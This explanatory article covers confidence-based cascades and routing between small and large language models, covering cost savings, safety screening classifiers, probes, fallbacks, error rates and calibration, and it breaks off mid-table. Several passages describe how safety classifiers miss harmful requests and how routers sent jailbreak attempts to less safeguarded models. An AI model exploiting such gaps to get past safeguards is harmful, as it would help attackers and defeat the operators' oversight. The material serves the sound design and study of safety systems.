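# Passing requests between small and large language models: confidence-based cascades and their safety risks

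## How a request passes between small and large models

A cascade is a sequence of AI models in which a cheaper model, the first stage, receives every request and passes only some of them to a costlier model, the second stage. Passing a request to the second stage is called escalation. Companies that serve language models (the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) build cascades mainly to catch dangerous use and to save money. The savings can be large. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared 12 commercial models in March 2023 and found that ten million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word) cost $30 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 20 cents with GPT-J, a much smaller model.

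"Small" is a relative term. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, found no accepted number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) that separates small models from large ones. In their usage, BERT, with 110 million parameters, is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is small compared with GPT-4. The first stage of a cascade can also be a classifier, a program that doesn't write text and only sorts requests into classes such as harmful and harmless.

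*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes a router, which picks one model before any answer exists, from a cascade of answering models, which runs the small model first and escalates if its answer looks poor. Routing avoids generating small-model answers that the system then discards, but cascading lets the system judge the answer as well as the question. Commercial services often combine the two.

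### Origins

The best-known early cascade found faces in photographs. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, scanned each image in small windows, almost none of which held a face, and put every window through a chain of up to 38 classifiers, simplest first. A window left the chain at its first rejection, so the detector computed on average 10 of its more than 6,000 features per window. Viola and Jones credited an earlier face detector, by Rowley and colleagues, with a similar two-step design. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) credits FrugalGPT (Chen and colleagues, 2023) with pioneering cascades between language models. Chen and colleagues cite Viola and Jones as forerunners but point out that older cascades assumed a fixed list of possible labels. A language model's answers aren't limited to such a list, so they needed a separate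 way to judge whether an answer was good. In 2025 cascades also began to guard frontier models, the most capable of their day. That July, OpenAI released a model that can operate a web browser, along with its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI escalated all prompts about biology to a higher tier of scrutiny before the model produced any output. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and Google DeepMind published one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

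### One question, three arrangements

Suppose a user asks why one strain of bird flu spreads between mammals when a closely related strain does not. The user might be a student, a vaccine researcher, or someone who hopes to make a virus more dangerous. The request is dual-use, meaning that an answer could help with legitimate work or with serious harm.

In a **cost cascade**, the small model answers first, and a scoring component gives the answer a confidence score that estimates how likely it is to be right. In FrugalGPT, the scorer is itself a small trained model that rates each answer between 0 and 1. The system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to return the answer or call the large model. With a threshold of 0.9, an answer scored 0.94 goes to the user and the large model never runs, while the large model replaces an answer scored 0.6 with a new one. The small model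 and the scorer therefore determine which requests reach the large model.

Nothing in this arrangement measures danger, so a correct but harmful answer from the small model scores well. If the small model refuses, a scorer that rates only answer quality may give the refusal a low score, which sends the question up to the model best able to answer it. An operator who wants protection has to add it separately.

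In a **screening cascade**, both stages are classifiers, and the model the user chose writes the answer. The first classifier reads every exchange, meaning the request together with the reply as it forms, and scores it for risky content. Only exchanges with high scores go to the second classifier, which is slower and more accurate, and only this classifier can stop the answer. The bird flu question would probably get a high score from the first classifier because it concerns how a pathogen spreads. The second would then have to distinguish a textbook explanation from help with a weapon.

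In the design by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. They could accept that many alarms because a first-stage alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. For the same reason, the first stage could use a weaker classifier that needed less compute. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, but accounted for roughly 77% of the total because it ran on every exchange.

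Kramár and colleagues let the small component decide more. Their first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (numbers the model already computes as it processes the text). A request passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold, and counts as an attack, with no further check, if the score is above an upper one. A large language model judges only the requests in between. On requests for help with cyber-attacks, a cascade that sent 8% of requests to the large model made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the large model alone, though the error bars were wide.

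**In a fallback**, a safety classifier screens requests to a capable model the user has chosen. When it flags a request, a different and usually less capable model responds instead. The classifier decides only whether the chosen model may answer, so the second model may still refuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, dual-use requests in virology fall back from Claude Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5, while everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, stay with Opus 5.5. The bird flu question could well count as dual-use virology, in which case the user would see a notice of the switch and an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic also routes a large share of dual-use biology requests from its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models to Opus models.

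A cost cascade sends a question to a larger model when the small model struggles, so the hardest virology questions tend to end with the most capable model. A fallback sends those same questions to a smaller model because of their subject.

### Counting the errors

Each of these systems compares a score with a threshold, and it will misclassify some requests wherever the operator sets that threshold. The usual measures of error can all be calculated from one small table. In this invented example, 10 of 100 biology requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 17 of the 100.

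| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Some researchers, including Kramár and colleagues, instead report the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

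Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 9 false alarms. But when harmful requests are rarer, precision falls even if the false positive rate stays the same. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%. Out of 100,000 requests, the classifier now flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so precision falls from 47% to under 1%. An operator who refused every flagged request would turn away more than 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Evaluating such a system therefore requires knowing how common harmful requests were in the test.

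Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Viola and Jones deliberately lowered the threshold of a two-feature first stage until it caught 100% of the faces in a validation set, and accepted a false positive rate of 40%. At those rates, the classifier in the table would flag all 10 harmful requests and 36 harmless ones, so 46 requests would escalate instead of 17. That may be acceptable if a second stage clears most of the 36, but very bad if each flag means a refusal. Later stages can clear false alarms, but they can't correct the misses caused by a high first-stage threshold, because the 2 harmful requests that the first stage passed as harmless never reach them.

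A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. Of 50 answers scored 0.8, for example, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are, an operator who accepts all 50 lets through 20 wrong answers instead of the expected 10. Moslem and Kelleher make calibration a condition of escalating by confidence, since a model's confidence is useful only where it tracks correctness. Engineers also use "calibrate" more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues "calibrated" their second-stage threshold so that the classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This determines how many flags the operator will see on similar traffic, but it doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

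All these figures apply to the requests they were measured on. If the requests in actual use differ from those (a distribution shift), a good classifier can perform badly. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

### Two meanings of "weaker"

Engineers often speak of sending a request to a "weaker" model, which can mean one that is less capable or one that is less well safeguarded. A model can be weaker in one sense without being weaker in the other. Passing a dangerous request to a less capable model tends to lower risk, because its answers help an attacker less. Risk tends to rise if the developer has safeguarded the model less well, because it then complies more often with requests it should refuse.

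The expected help an attacker gets from a harmful request is roughly *c* × *u*, where *c* is the chance that the model complies and *u* is how useful its answer then is to the attacker, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the large model complies 5% of the time and its answers score 100. The expected help is 5. A less capable model with equally good safeguards, whose answers score 40, gives 2. If it has poor safeguards and complies half the time, it gives 20, four times as much as the large model. The two models give equal expected help when the less capable one complies 12.5% of the time. In general, handing a request to the less capable model lowers risk only if compliance rises by a smaller factor than usefulness falls.

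Usefulness also depends on the question. If both models can answer it fully, *u* is the same for both, and the gap in capability gives no protection. The first sense of "weaker" therefore matters most for hard requests, such as planning a long research project, and little for facts found in textbooks.

Anthropic's fallbacks rely on this first sense. *Refusals and fallback* describes safeguards that Anthropic sets for each model and subject "in line with the model's capability". Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. The second sense still matters, since the fallback model must refuse what it should. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, which takes over cybersecurity requests from Opus 5, has its own safety systems. These statements by a company about its own products explain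 the reasoning well enough, but an outside judge would want measured values for both *c* and *u*.

The second sense appears in systems that were not built for safety. Moslem and Kelleher describe a benchmark by Kassem and colleagues that tested routers trained on human preferences between answers. These routers can choose a model by the broad category of a request, which led them to send jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to weaker, less safe models. The designers did not intend this, but choosing models only by price and answer quality does not prevent it.

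Whether a hand-over lowers risk also depends on what the system would otherwise have done. If the large model would have answered all 17 flagged requests in the table, a well-safeguarded fallback reduces the help given in response to the 8 harmful ones. If the system would have refused them all, the same fallback adds risk because it gives an attacker another model to try, though the 9 people with harmless questions now get an answer.

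## Letting a small model answer first to save money

Chen and colleagues introduce FrugalGPT with the example of a small business that uses GPT-4 to answer 360,000 customer questions a month. Each question comes with about 1,800 tokens of prompt and gets about 80 tokens of answer. At $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, the business pays about $21,200 a month. If a cheaper model could answer most of these questions correctly, the business is wasting most of this money, but it can't tell in advance which questions those are. The paper's price table lists $30 for ten million input tokens, but at the rate above they would cost $300, so the table's label is probably off by a factor of ten. This doesn't affect the ratio between the models' prices, which is what matters for a cascade.

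### How FrugalGPT works

Chen and colleagues treated this as a budget problem. The user sets a limit on the average cost per question, and the system should give as many correct answers as it can within that limit.

The models form a chain, and each stage has its own threshold for accepting an answer. A scorer reads the question and the answer together, and if the score is below that stage's threshold, the question goes to the next model. If no answer passes, the system returns the last model's answer.

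Chen and colleagues used DistilBERT as the scorer, a language model far smaller than any of the 12 candidates for the chain. They trained it on questions with known correct answers to predict whether a given answer to a question was right.

An optimiser chooses which models enter the chain, in what order, and with what thresholds. Twelve models allow 1,320 ordered chains of three, each with its own range of thresholds, so testing every combination would take too long. The optimiser skips chains whose models rarely disagree, since a model that gives the same answers as the one before it adds cost without improving accuracy. It also measures the trade-off between cost and accuracy at a few points and interpolates between them.

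All this requires labelled examples that resemble the questions the system will receive later. Chen and colleagues regard the training as a one-time expense, which pays off if the system answers more questions than were used to train it.

### What FrugalGPT saved

The experiments used chains of three models on three datasets. HEADLINES contains 10,000 news headlines, and the task is to say what each implies for the price of gold (up, down, neutral or nothing). OVERRULING contains 2,400 sentences from legal documents, and some of these sentences overrule an earlier case. COQA contains 7,982 reading-comprehension questions.

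The well-known figure of "up to 98%" is how much a cascade can save while matching the accuracy of the best single model. On HEADLINES, GPT-4 cost $33.10 and the cascade reached the same accuracy for $0.60, a saving of 98.3%. The saving was 73.3% on OVERRULING and 59.2% on COQA.

Chen and colleagues also describe in detail a HEADLINES cascade with a budget of $6.50, about eleven times what the cheapest cascade that matched GPT-4's accuracy spent. The optimiser put GPT-J first with a threshold of 0.96, then J1-L (a 7.5-billion-parameter model from AI21) with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 last. The thresholds may differ so much because rejecting GPT-J's answer only means paying for J1-L, whereas rejecting J1-L's means paying for GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate.

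A cascade can beat its own best model because models get different questions wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. On COQA, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-3 was right on 13% of all questions. These shares are upper limits on the gain, since the system benefits only when the scorer accepts the cheaper model's correct answer. In one COQA example, all three models gave the same answer, but the scorer gave low scores to the first two, so the system paid for all three.

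These results reflect the models and prices of early 2023. Two of the three tasks also had a short list of possible answers, which are much easier to score than a page of advice. Operators who handle open-ended requests can't count on saving 98%.

### Choosing a model before it answers

A router chooses a model based only on the question. RouteLLM, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, learns from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. For each new question, it estimates the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and uses that estimate to choose between them.

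Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out when routing is better and when cascading is. For each question, they give every model a value equal to its expected quality minus λ times its cost, where λ reflects how much the operator cares about money. A router picks the model with the highest value. A cascade can revise its estimate of quality after a model answers, and it is worth running only if that makes the estimate much more accurate. Otherwise it is better to send the question straight to the most suitable model.

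Their experiments fit this account. On a mixture of maths and programming questions, where the estimator knew the type of each question, routing scored 58.2 and a cascade with fixed thresholds scored 47.0 on a measure that averages quality over a range of budgets. On SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, the question gave little information, but the benchmark's tests showed whether a repair worked. With five models to choose from, routing scored 39.4 and the fixed-threshold cascade scored 45.9.

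A router can also do no better than assigning questions to models blindly. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested a trained router on 2,500 maths questions. With the router, 96.28% of the answers were correct, compared with 96.32% for blind assignment at the same total cost.

### Letting the small model check itself

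FrugalGPT's scorer needs training for each task. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) replaces that scorer by having the small model check its own answers. The model first answers a question about a text. The system then asks it several times whether the answer agrees with the text, and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the confidence score. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990. The text gives the date as about 2737 BC, and the same model rejected the answer when checking it.

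The method needs a text to check against, so Aggarwal and colleagues exclude general-knowledge questions and commonsense reasoning. Because the verdicts are also noisy, they tested two ways of acting on them: a plain threshold and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for making decisions from unreliable observations. The POMDP learns from as few as 50 examples what each score implies about every model's chance of success. On questions about research papers, with Mistral 7B as the small model, it learned that low scores often marked questions that GPT-4 couldn't answer either. In those cases it returned the small model's answer instead of paying for a GPT-4 call that was likely to fail too.

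Aggarwal and colleagues paired three small models with GPT-4 on five datasets and reported cutting costs by more than half at comparable performance. The POMDP matched or beat the plain threshold in 13 of the 15 combinations of small model and dataset, but usually by a small margin, so most of the benefit came from the self-check. FrugalGPT's method did worse than a random mix of the two models in 4 of the 15. AutoMix's own designers ran this comparison. They assumed that GPT-4 costs 60 to 200 times as much as the small model, though they also found gains on many of the datasets when it costs only 10 times as much.

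### Skipping and reordering models

FrugalGPT and the two-model version of AutoMix always start with the small model. Dekoninck and colleagues propose cascade routing, which can start with any model, skip models and go back to cheaper ones. After each answer, it compares the value of stopping with the value of running each possible set of further models.

Suppose the small model costs 0.5 and has an expected quality of 0.5, while the large one costs 1 and has an expected quality of 0.8. If money matters little (λ = 0.1), the small model's value is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the large one's is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the system runs the large model first. If the large model's answer then has an estimated quality of only 0.1, stopping is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and running the small model as well is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the system also runs the small model. If money matters more (λ = 1), the small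 model's value is 0 and the large one's is −0.2, so the system starts with the small model, as an ordinary cascade would.

On SWE-Bench, cascade routing beat earlier methods by up to 14 points, with most of the gain coming from a better rule for when to stop. The improved rule takes into account whether a later model is likely to do better on the particular question, which a fixed threshold does not. With ten models, Dekoninck and colleagues' improved cascade scored 53.2 in a fixed order and only 54.1 when it could also skip and reorder models. The experiment assumed that the system could run the benchmark's own tests on each repair, whereas an operator facing a new fault would have to write the tests first. On ordinary question sets, where the researchers had no accurate way to estimate quality, cascade routing gained at most 1.2 points.

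### What a cascade costs

Every request pays for the small model, and the escalated share also pays for the large one. If the small model costs *s* per request, the large one costs *l*, and the system escalates a share *e* of requests, then

mean cost = *s* + *e* × *l*

If a small model costs $0.001 per request, a large one costs $0.02, and the small model escalates 30% of requests, the mean cost per request is 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = $0.007. Sending every request to the large model costs $0.02 per request, so the cascade saves 65%.

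The cascade is cheaper as long as *s* + *e* × *l* is less than *l*, which means that *e* must stay below 1 − *s*/*l*. Here the break-even point is 1 − 0.001/0.02 = 95%, so the small model only has to settle more than one request in 20, which even a poor one can do. The share it must settle rises as the prices converge. If the small model cost $0.01, it would have to settle more than half of the requests.

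Checking the answers also costs money. If each check costs *k*, the mean cost becomes *s* + *k* + *e* × *l*, and the break-even point falls to 1 − (*s* + *k*)/*l*. The table uses the example's prices and escalation rate and varies only the check, whose prices are invented.

| How the system checks an answer | Cost per check | Mean cost per request | Saving | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
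| Free score | $0 | $0.0070 | 65% | 95% |
| Small trained scorer | $0.0001 | $0.0071 | 64.5% | 94.5% |
| Small model checks itself once | $0.001 | $0.0080 | 60% | 90% |
| Mid-priced model as judge | $0.01 | $0.0170 | 15% | 45% |

Checking the small model's answers with a trained scorer like FrugalGPT's barely reduces the saving, but a judge that costs half as much as the large model uses up most of it. Elbakoury and colleagues measured the effect of checking costs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a separate call to Luna rated the answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was too low. Using Sol for everything would have cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of checking were left out.

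The formula also assumes that escalated requests are no longer than the rest, but hard requests are often longer. Suppose the 30% that escalate are three times as long as the others, so that each costs $0.003 with the small model and $0.06 with the large one. Sending every request to the large model now costs $0.032 per request on average, and the cascade costs $0.0196. The saving drops from 65% to 39%, even though the prices per token and the escalation rate haven't changed.

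**Waiting time** follows the same pattern as cost. Suppose the small model takes 1 second, the scorer 0.1 seconds and the large model 4 seconds, and 30% of requests escalate. The average wait falls from 4 seconds to 1.1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.3 seconds, but escalated requests take 5.1 seconds, longer than they would without a cascade. If the scorer needs the complete answer, the system also can't show the small model's text as it is generated.

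### What happens to accuracy

The cascade's accuracy depends on how often the small model's accepted answers are right and how often the large model is right on escalated requests, which the small model has already had trouble answering.

Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time and the large one 95%. The scorer accepts 70% of the small model's answers, and 95% of those are right. On the harder requests that escalate, the large model is right only 85% of the time. The cascade is then right on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 92% of requests, so the operator gives up 3 percentage points of accuracy for the 65% saving. Escalating a random 30% of requests instead would lower accuracy to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 84.5%. The scorer therefore adds 7.5 percentage points of accuracy at almost the same cost, provided that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

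A common error is to assume that the large model is as accurate on escalated requests as it is overall, which would predict 95% here instead of 92%. In the GSM8K experiment, Sol was right on 97.88% of all questions but only 94.12% of those that were escalated. Using the overall figure would have given a prediction of 98.92% for the cascade, but Elbakoury and colleagues observed 97.95%. The cascade answered about one more question correctly out of 1,319 than Sol alone, so it saved money without a measurable loss of accuracy. This was a single test of one pair of models, on problems that are easy for both.

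A cascade can have high average accuracy and still fail seriously on one kind of request. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a small model that is right on 99% of requests but wrong on every question about one kind of drug interaction. If the cascade's scorer misses those errors, the cascade could meet an overall target of 99% while giving a wrong answer to everyone who asks about that interaction. They recommend setting a separate minimum accuracy for each group of requests that the operator wants to protect.

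### When a third model pays

Chen and colleagues used chains of three models but didn't test whether two would have done as well. Bouchard (2026) made that comparison in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, also an unreviewed preprint. Using eight models, five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence, he searched for the best chain at each of 500 budgets. He chose the models and thresholds using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

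The best two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Chains of up to three, four or five models did no better than pairs in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain from allowing more models was 0.43 points.

Overfitting is part of the explanation. A longer chain has more thresholds to tune, and some settings that work well on the tuning questions fail on new ones. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, which favors long chains, adding a third model never gained more than 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks, and rarely more than 0.5.

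The larger obstacle is that a low score doesn't show whether another model would do better. The small model may have failed on a question other models can answer, in which case escalation helps. Or the question may be hard for every model, so that each further stage costs money and still gives a wrong answer. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that ranked a right answer from the current model above a wrong one 90% of the time. When the scores tracked only that model's errors, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared across models, even though they ranked the current model's answers just as accurately. The real scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 63% to 80% of the time.

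Bouchard treats the scores as free and averages over budgets, so an operator with one fixed budget might still find a use for a third model. Elbakoury and colleagues construct a case in which removing a seemingly useless stage raises the total cost. Three models cost 1, 2 and 100 per request. The cheapest settles only 10% of requests, too few to justify its price if the middle model would otherwise settle them. But the middle model's checker would reject those requests and send them to the most expensive model. With all three models the mean cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8, and without the cheapest it is 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22. An operator can decide whether to include an extra stage by comparing the cost of the whole chain with and without it, on requests not used for tuning. On Bouchard's evidence, an operator should start with two models and add a third only if this comparison justifies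 it.

### What the scorer learns to predict

FrugalGPT's scorer, AutoMix's self-check and Bouchard's scores all estimate whether an answer is correct. None of them uses labels for whether an answer could help someone do harm, so moving the threshold can't make the cascade predictably safer, and harmful prompts may well stay with the small model.

According to Elbakoury and colleagues, some operators add a rule about risk, often sending medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model even when they look easy. This protects users from wrong answers, but it also means that someone planning a cyber-attack is sent to the model most able to help them.

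## Measuring whether the small model's confidence can be trusted

A cost cascade can get its confidence score from a trained scorer, as FrugalGPT does, or from the small model's own probabilities, internal activations, or repeated answers to the same question.

| Signal | How the system gets it | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | Reads the probability of each token the model wrote | Almost none |
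| Token entropy | Measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ | Several more small-model answers, plus a comparison |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | A few tokens or a second call |
| Trained scorer | Runs a small model trained on graded answers | Small, after the cost of grading |
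| Hidden-state reading | Runs a small classifier on the model's internal activations | Small, after the cost of grading |

Researchers often compare confidence signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a signal gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

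### The model's own probabilities

On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. A longer answer has one probability per token, and these have to be combined. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two obvious ways of doing this are both biased by answer length. Multiplying the probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. Ten tokens at 95% each score 60%, while a hundred score 0.6%, so the cascade escalates long answers to the large model even when they are good. Averaging the probabilities tends to over-correct, so the cascade escalates short answers instead.

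Either method can also hide one doubtful token among many safe ones. If 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 10%, the geometric average is 88%, yet that one token may be the name or date the user asked for. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at the low end of the list of token probabilities, for example the least probable token. The best point on the list varied between datasets, so they trained a small rule to combine several points. This rule was the most consistent method in their tests with FLAN-T5, a family of Google models.

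Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probability is across all the tokens it could write at each step. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit of entropy, while a token at 99% with a single rival gives about 0.08. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, September 2026) tested this signal with seven pairs of models on five sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The small models had between 360 million and 1 billion parameters. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and question set, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits. It was nearly identical for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Mudgal attributes this to small models answering such questions with a bare "A" or "Yes" and giving each token a probability above 99.9%.

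Part of this result may be a measurement error. In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that gave "D" a probability above 99.9% would almost never produce four different letters in five tries. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, did find a weak signal in the token probabilities of Gemma 3 1B, with an AUROC of 0.647 on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. On synthetic sums, however, its AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

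### Agreement between repeated samples

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. To compute semantic entropy, the system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Five identical answers give 0 bits and five different ones give 2.32. In Mudgal's example, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 1.92 bits. That was above the threshold of 1.34, so the system escalated the question and the larger model answered it correctly.

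Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten samples from Gemma 3 1B for each of 250 GSM8K problems. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, far higher than token probability's, and scored 0.863 on another 150 problems. They also checked whether semantic entropy was only tracking how hard each question looked. On the synthetic sums it was, since it scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so semantic entropy added information there.

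The grouping can go wrong. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, and the system counted them as disagreeing. Comparing only the final answers fixed this. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is a harder problem. Gemma 3 1B did this so consistently in Mudgal's tests that its semantic entropy was near zero on every dataset, and the system had no basis for escalating. The same model gave a strong signal on GSM8K, so an operator can't assume that a signal tested on one task will work on another.

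Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because the cascade does it on every request. Pishehvar and colleagues assumed that an answer from the large model, Gemma 3 12B, takes 12 times as much compute as one from the small model. With ten samples and 56% of questions escalated, each question takes as much compute as 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 small-model answers on average, compared with 12 for using the large model alone. Five samples detected errors as well as ten (AUROC 0.865) and reduced the average to between 9.8 and 11.6, with accuracy at least equal to the large model's. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791.

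Mudgal reports accuracy gains of up to 50 percentage points from escalating on semantic entropy, measured on 20 to 50 questions per combination. In the two cases with a 50-point gain, the small model had scored 15% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model answering in a form the grading program could read.

### Stated confidence, trained scorers and hidden states

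Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, and it works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates the number like any other text, and the evidence that it is reliable is mixed. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) cites work by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence beat token probabilities in some settings. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, cite benchmarks on which stated confidence did very poorly, especially for smaller models, which go first in a cascade.

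A trained scorer such as FrugalGPT's takes little compute to run but may fail on questions unlike its training examples. Warren and Dras use the small model's hidden states instead. They apply the model's output layer to several intermediate layers to see how early each possible answer becomes likely and whether it stays likely. A separate, very small model predicts from the question alone how confident the large model would be. A classifier then uses both to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. On hard multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2 models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, this method needed up to 42.5% fewer escalations than standard cascades. It requires access to the small model's hidden states, which companies that rent a model usually don't have, and the operator must first run the large model on a set of training questions.

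### When a confidence threshold is enough

The simplest deferral rule (deferral is another word for escalation) is to escalate when the small model's confidence is below a threshold. This rule ignores the large model, although the benefit of escalating depends on both. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two models, which is to escalate when

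P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > *c*

where *c* is the smallest gain that justifies the cost of the large model.

Suppose *c* is 0.1. On one question, the small model has a 60% chance of being right and the large model has a 95% chance. On another, the chances are 30% and 35%. The best rule escalates the first question, because the gain of 0.35 exceeds *c*, but not the second, because the gain is only 0.05. A confidence threshold of 0.5 does the opposite, escalating only the question that the large model will probably get wrong too.

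If the large model is equally likely to be right on every request, lower confidence from the small model always means a larger gain from passing the request on, so a simple confidence threshold makes the same choices as the best rule. A large model that is nearly always right comes close to meeting this condition. The threshold also works when the large model's accuracy varies, as long as the gain still rises as the small model's confidence falls.

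Jitkrittum and colleagues built three cases with image classifiers in which the orders differ. In the first, the larger model was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in a collection but on only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. A confidence threshold sent it all kinds of pictures, including kinds it classified poorly. In the second, the training images of up to 25 out of 100 classes had random labels, so both models were at chance on those classes and escalating didn't help. The third involved a distribution shift, in which some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model was more accurate than the small one on the rare classes, which a threshold on the small model's confidence can't account for.

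In all three cases, a small network trained to use the small model's output to predict the gain did better than the threshold. The network brought little benefit when the larger model was a good generalist. It could also overfit, as in a version of the dog experiment where it learned the training images well but failed on new ones.

Language models show the same problem. On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues' two models both failed on the same 43% of problems. Semantic entropy was good at finding the small model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.871, but this fell to 0.734 for errors that the large model would correct, and to 0.648 on the second set of problems. The requests worth escalating tend to be of medium difficulty, since the small model can handle the easy ones and both models fail on the hardest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a milder case. JEV, a model that judges other models' answers,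 made 75 errors on the JudgeBench benchmark, and GPT-6 made the same error on 15 of them. Escalating to GPT-6 could therefore correct at most 60.

An operator can check both conditions directly on graded examples. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of scoring educational assessments, requires that the small model do worse on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and that the large model do better than the small one on the escalated cases. In all three model families tested, the large model agreed more closely with human labels on the escalated cases. The gain was 0.17 to 0.26 in kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The GPT pair had the smallest gain and escalated 47% of cases, many of them fairly easy, while the Claude pair escalated 7%.

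### Measuring calibration

A threshold only needs scores that rank requests by how likely the small model is to answer them correctly. Calibration matters when an operator wants to know how many errors a threshold will let through, or to compare scores from two models. High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but much more overconfident.

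The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The following example uses 1,000 invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
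| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
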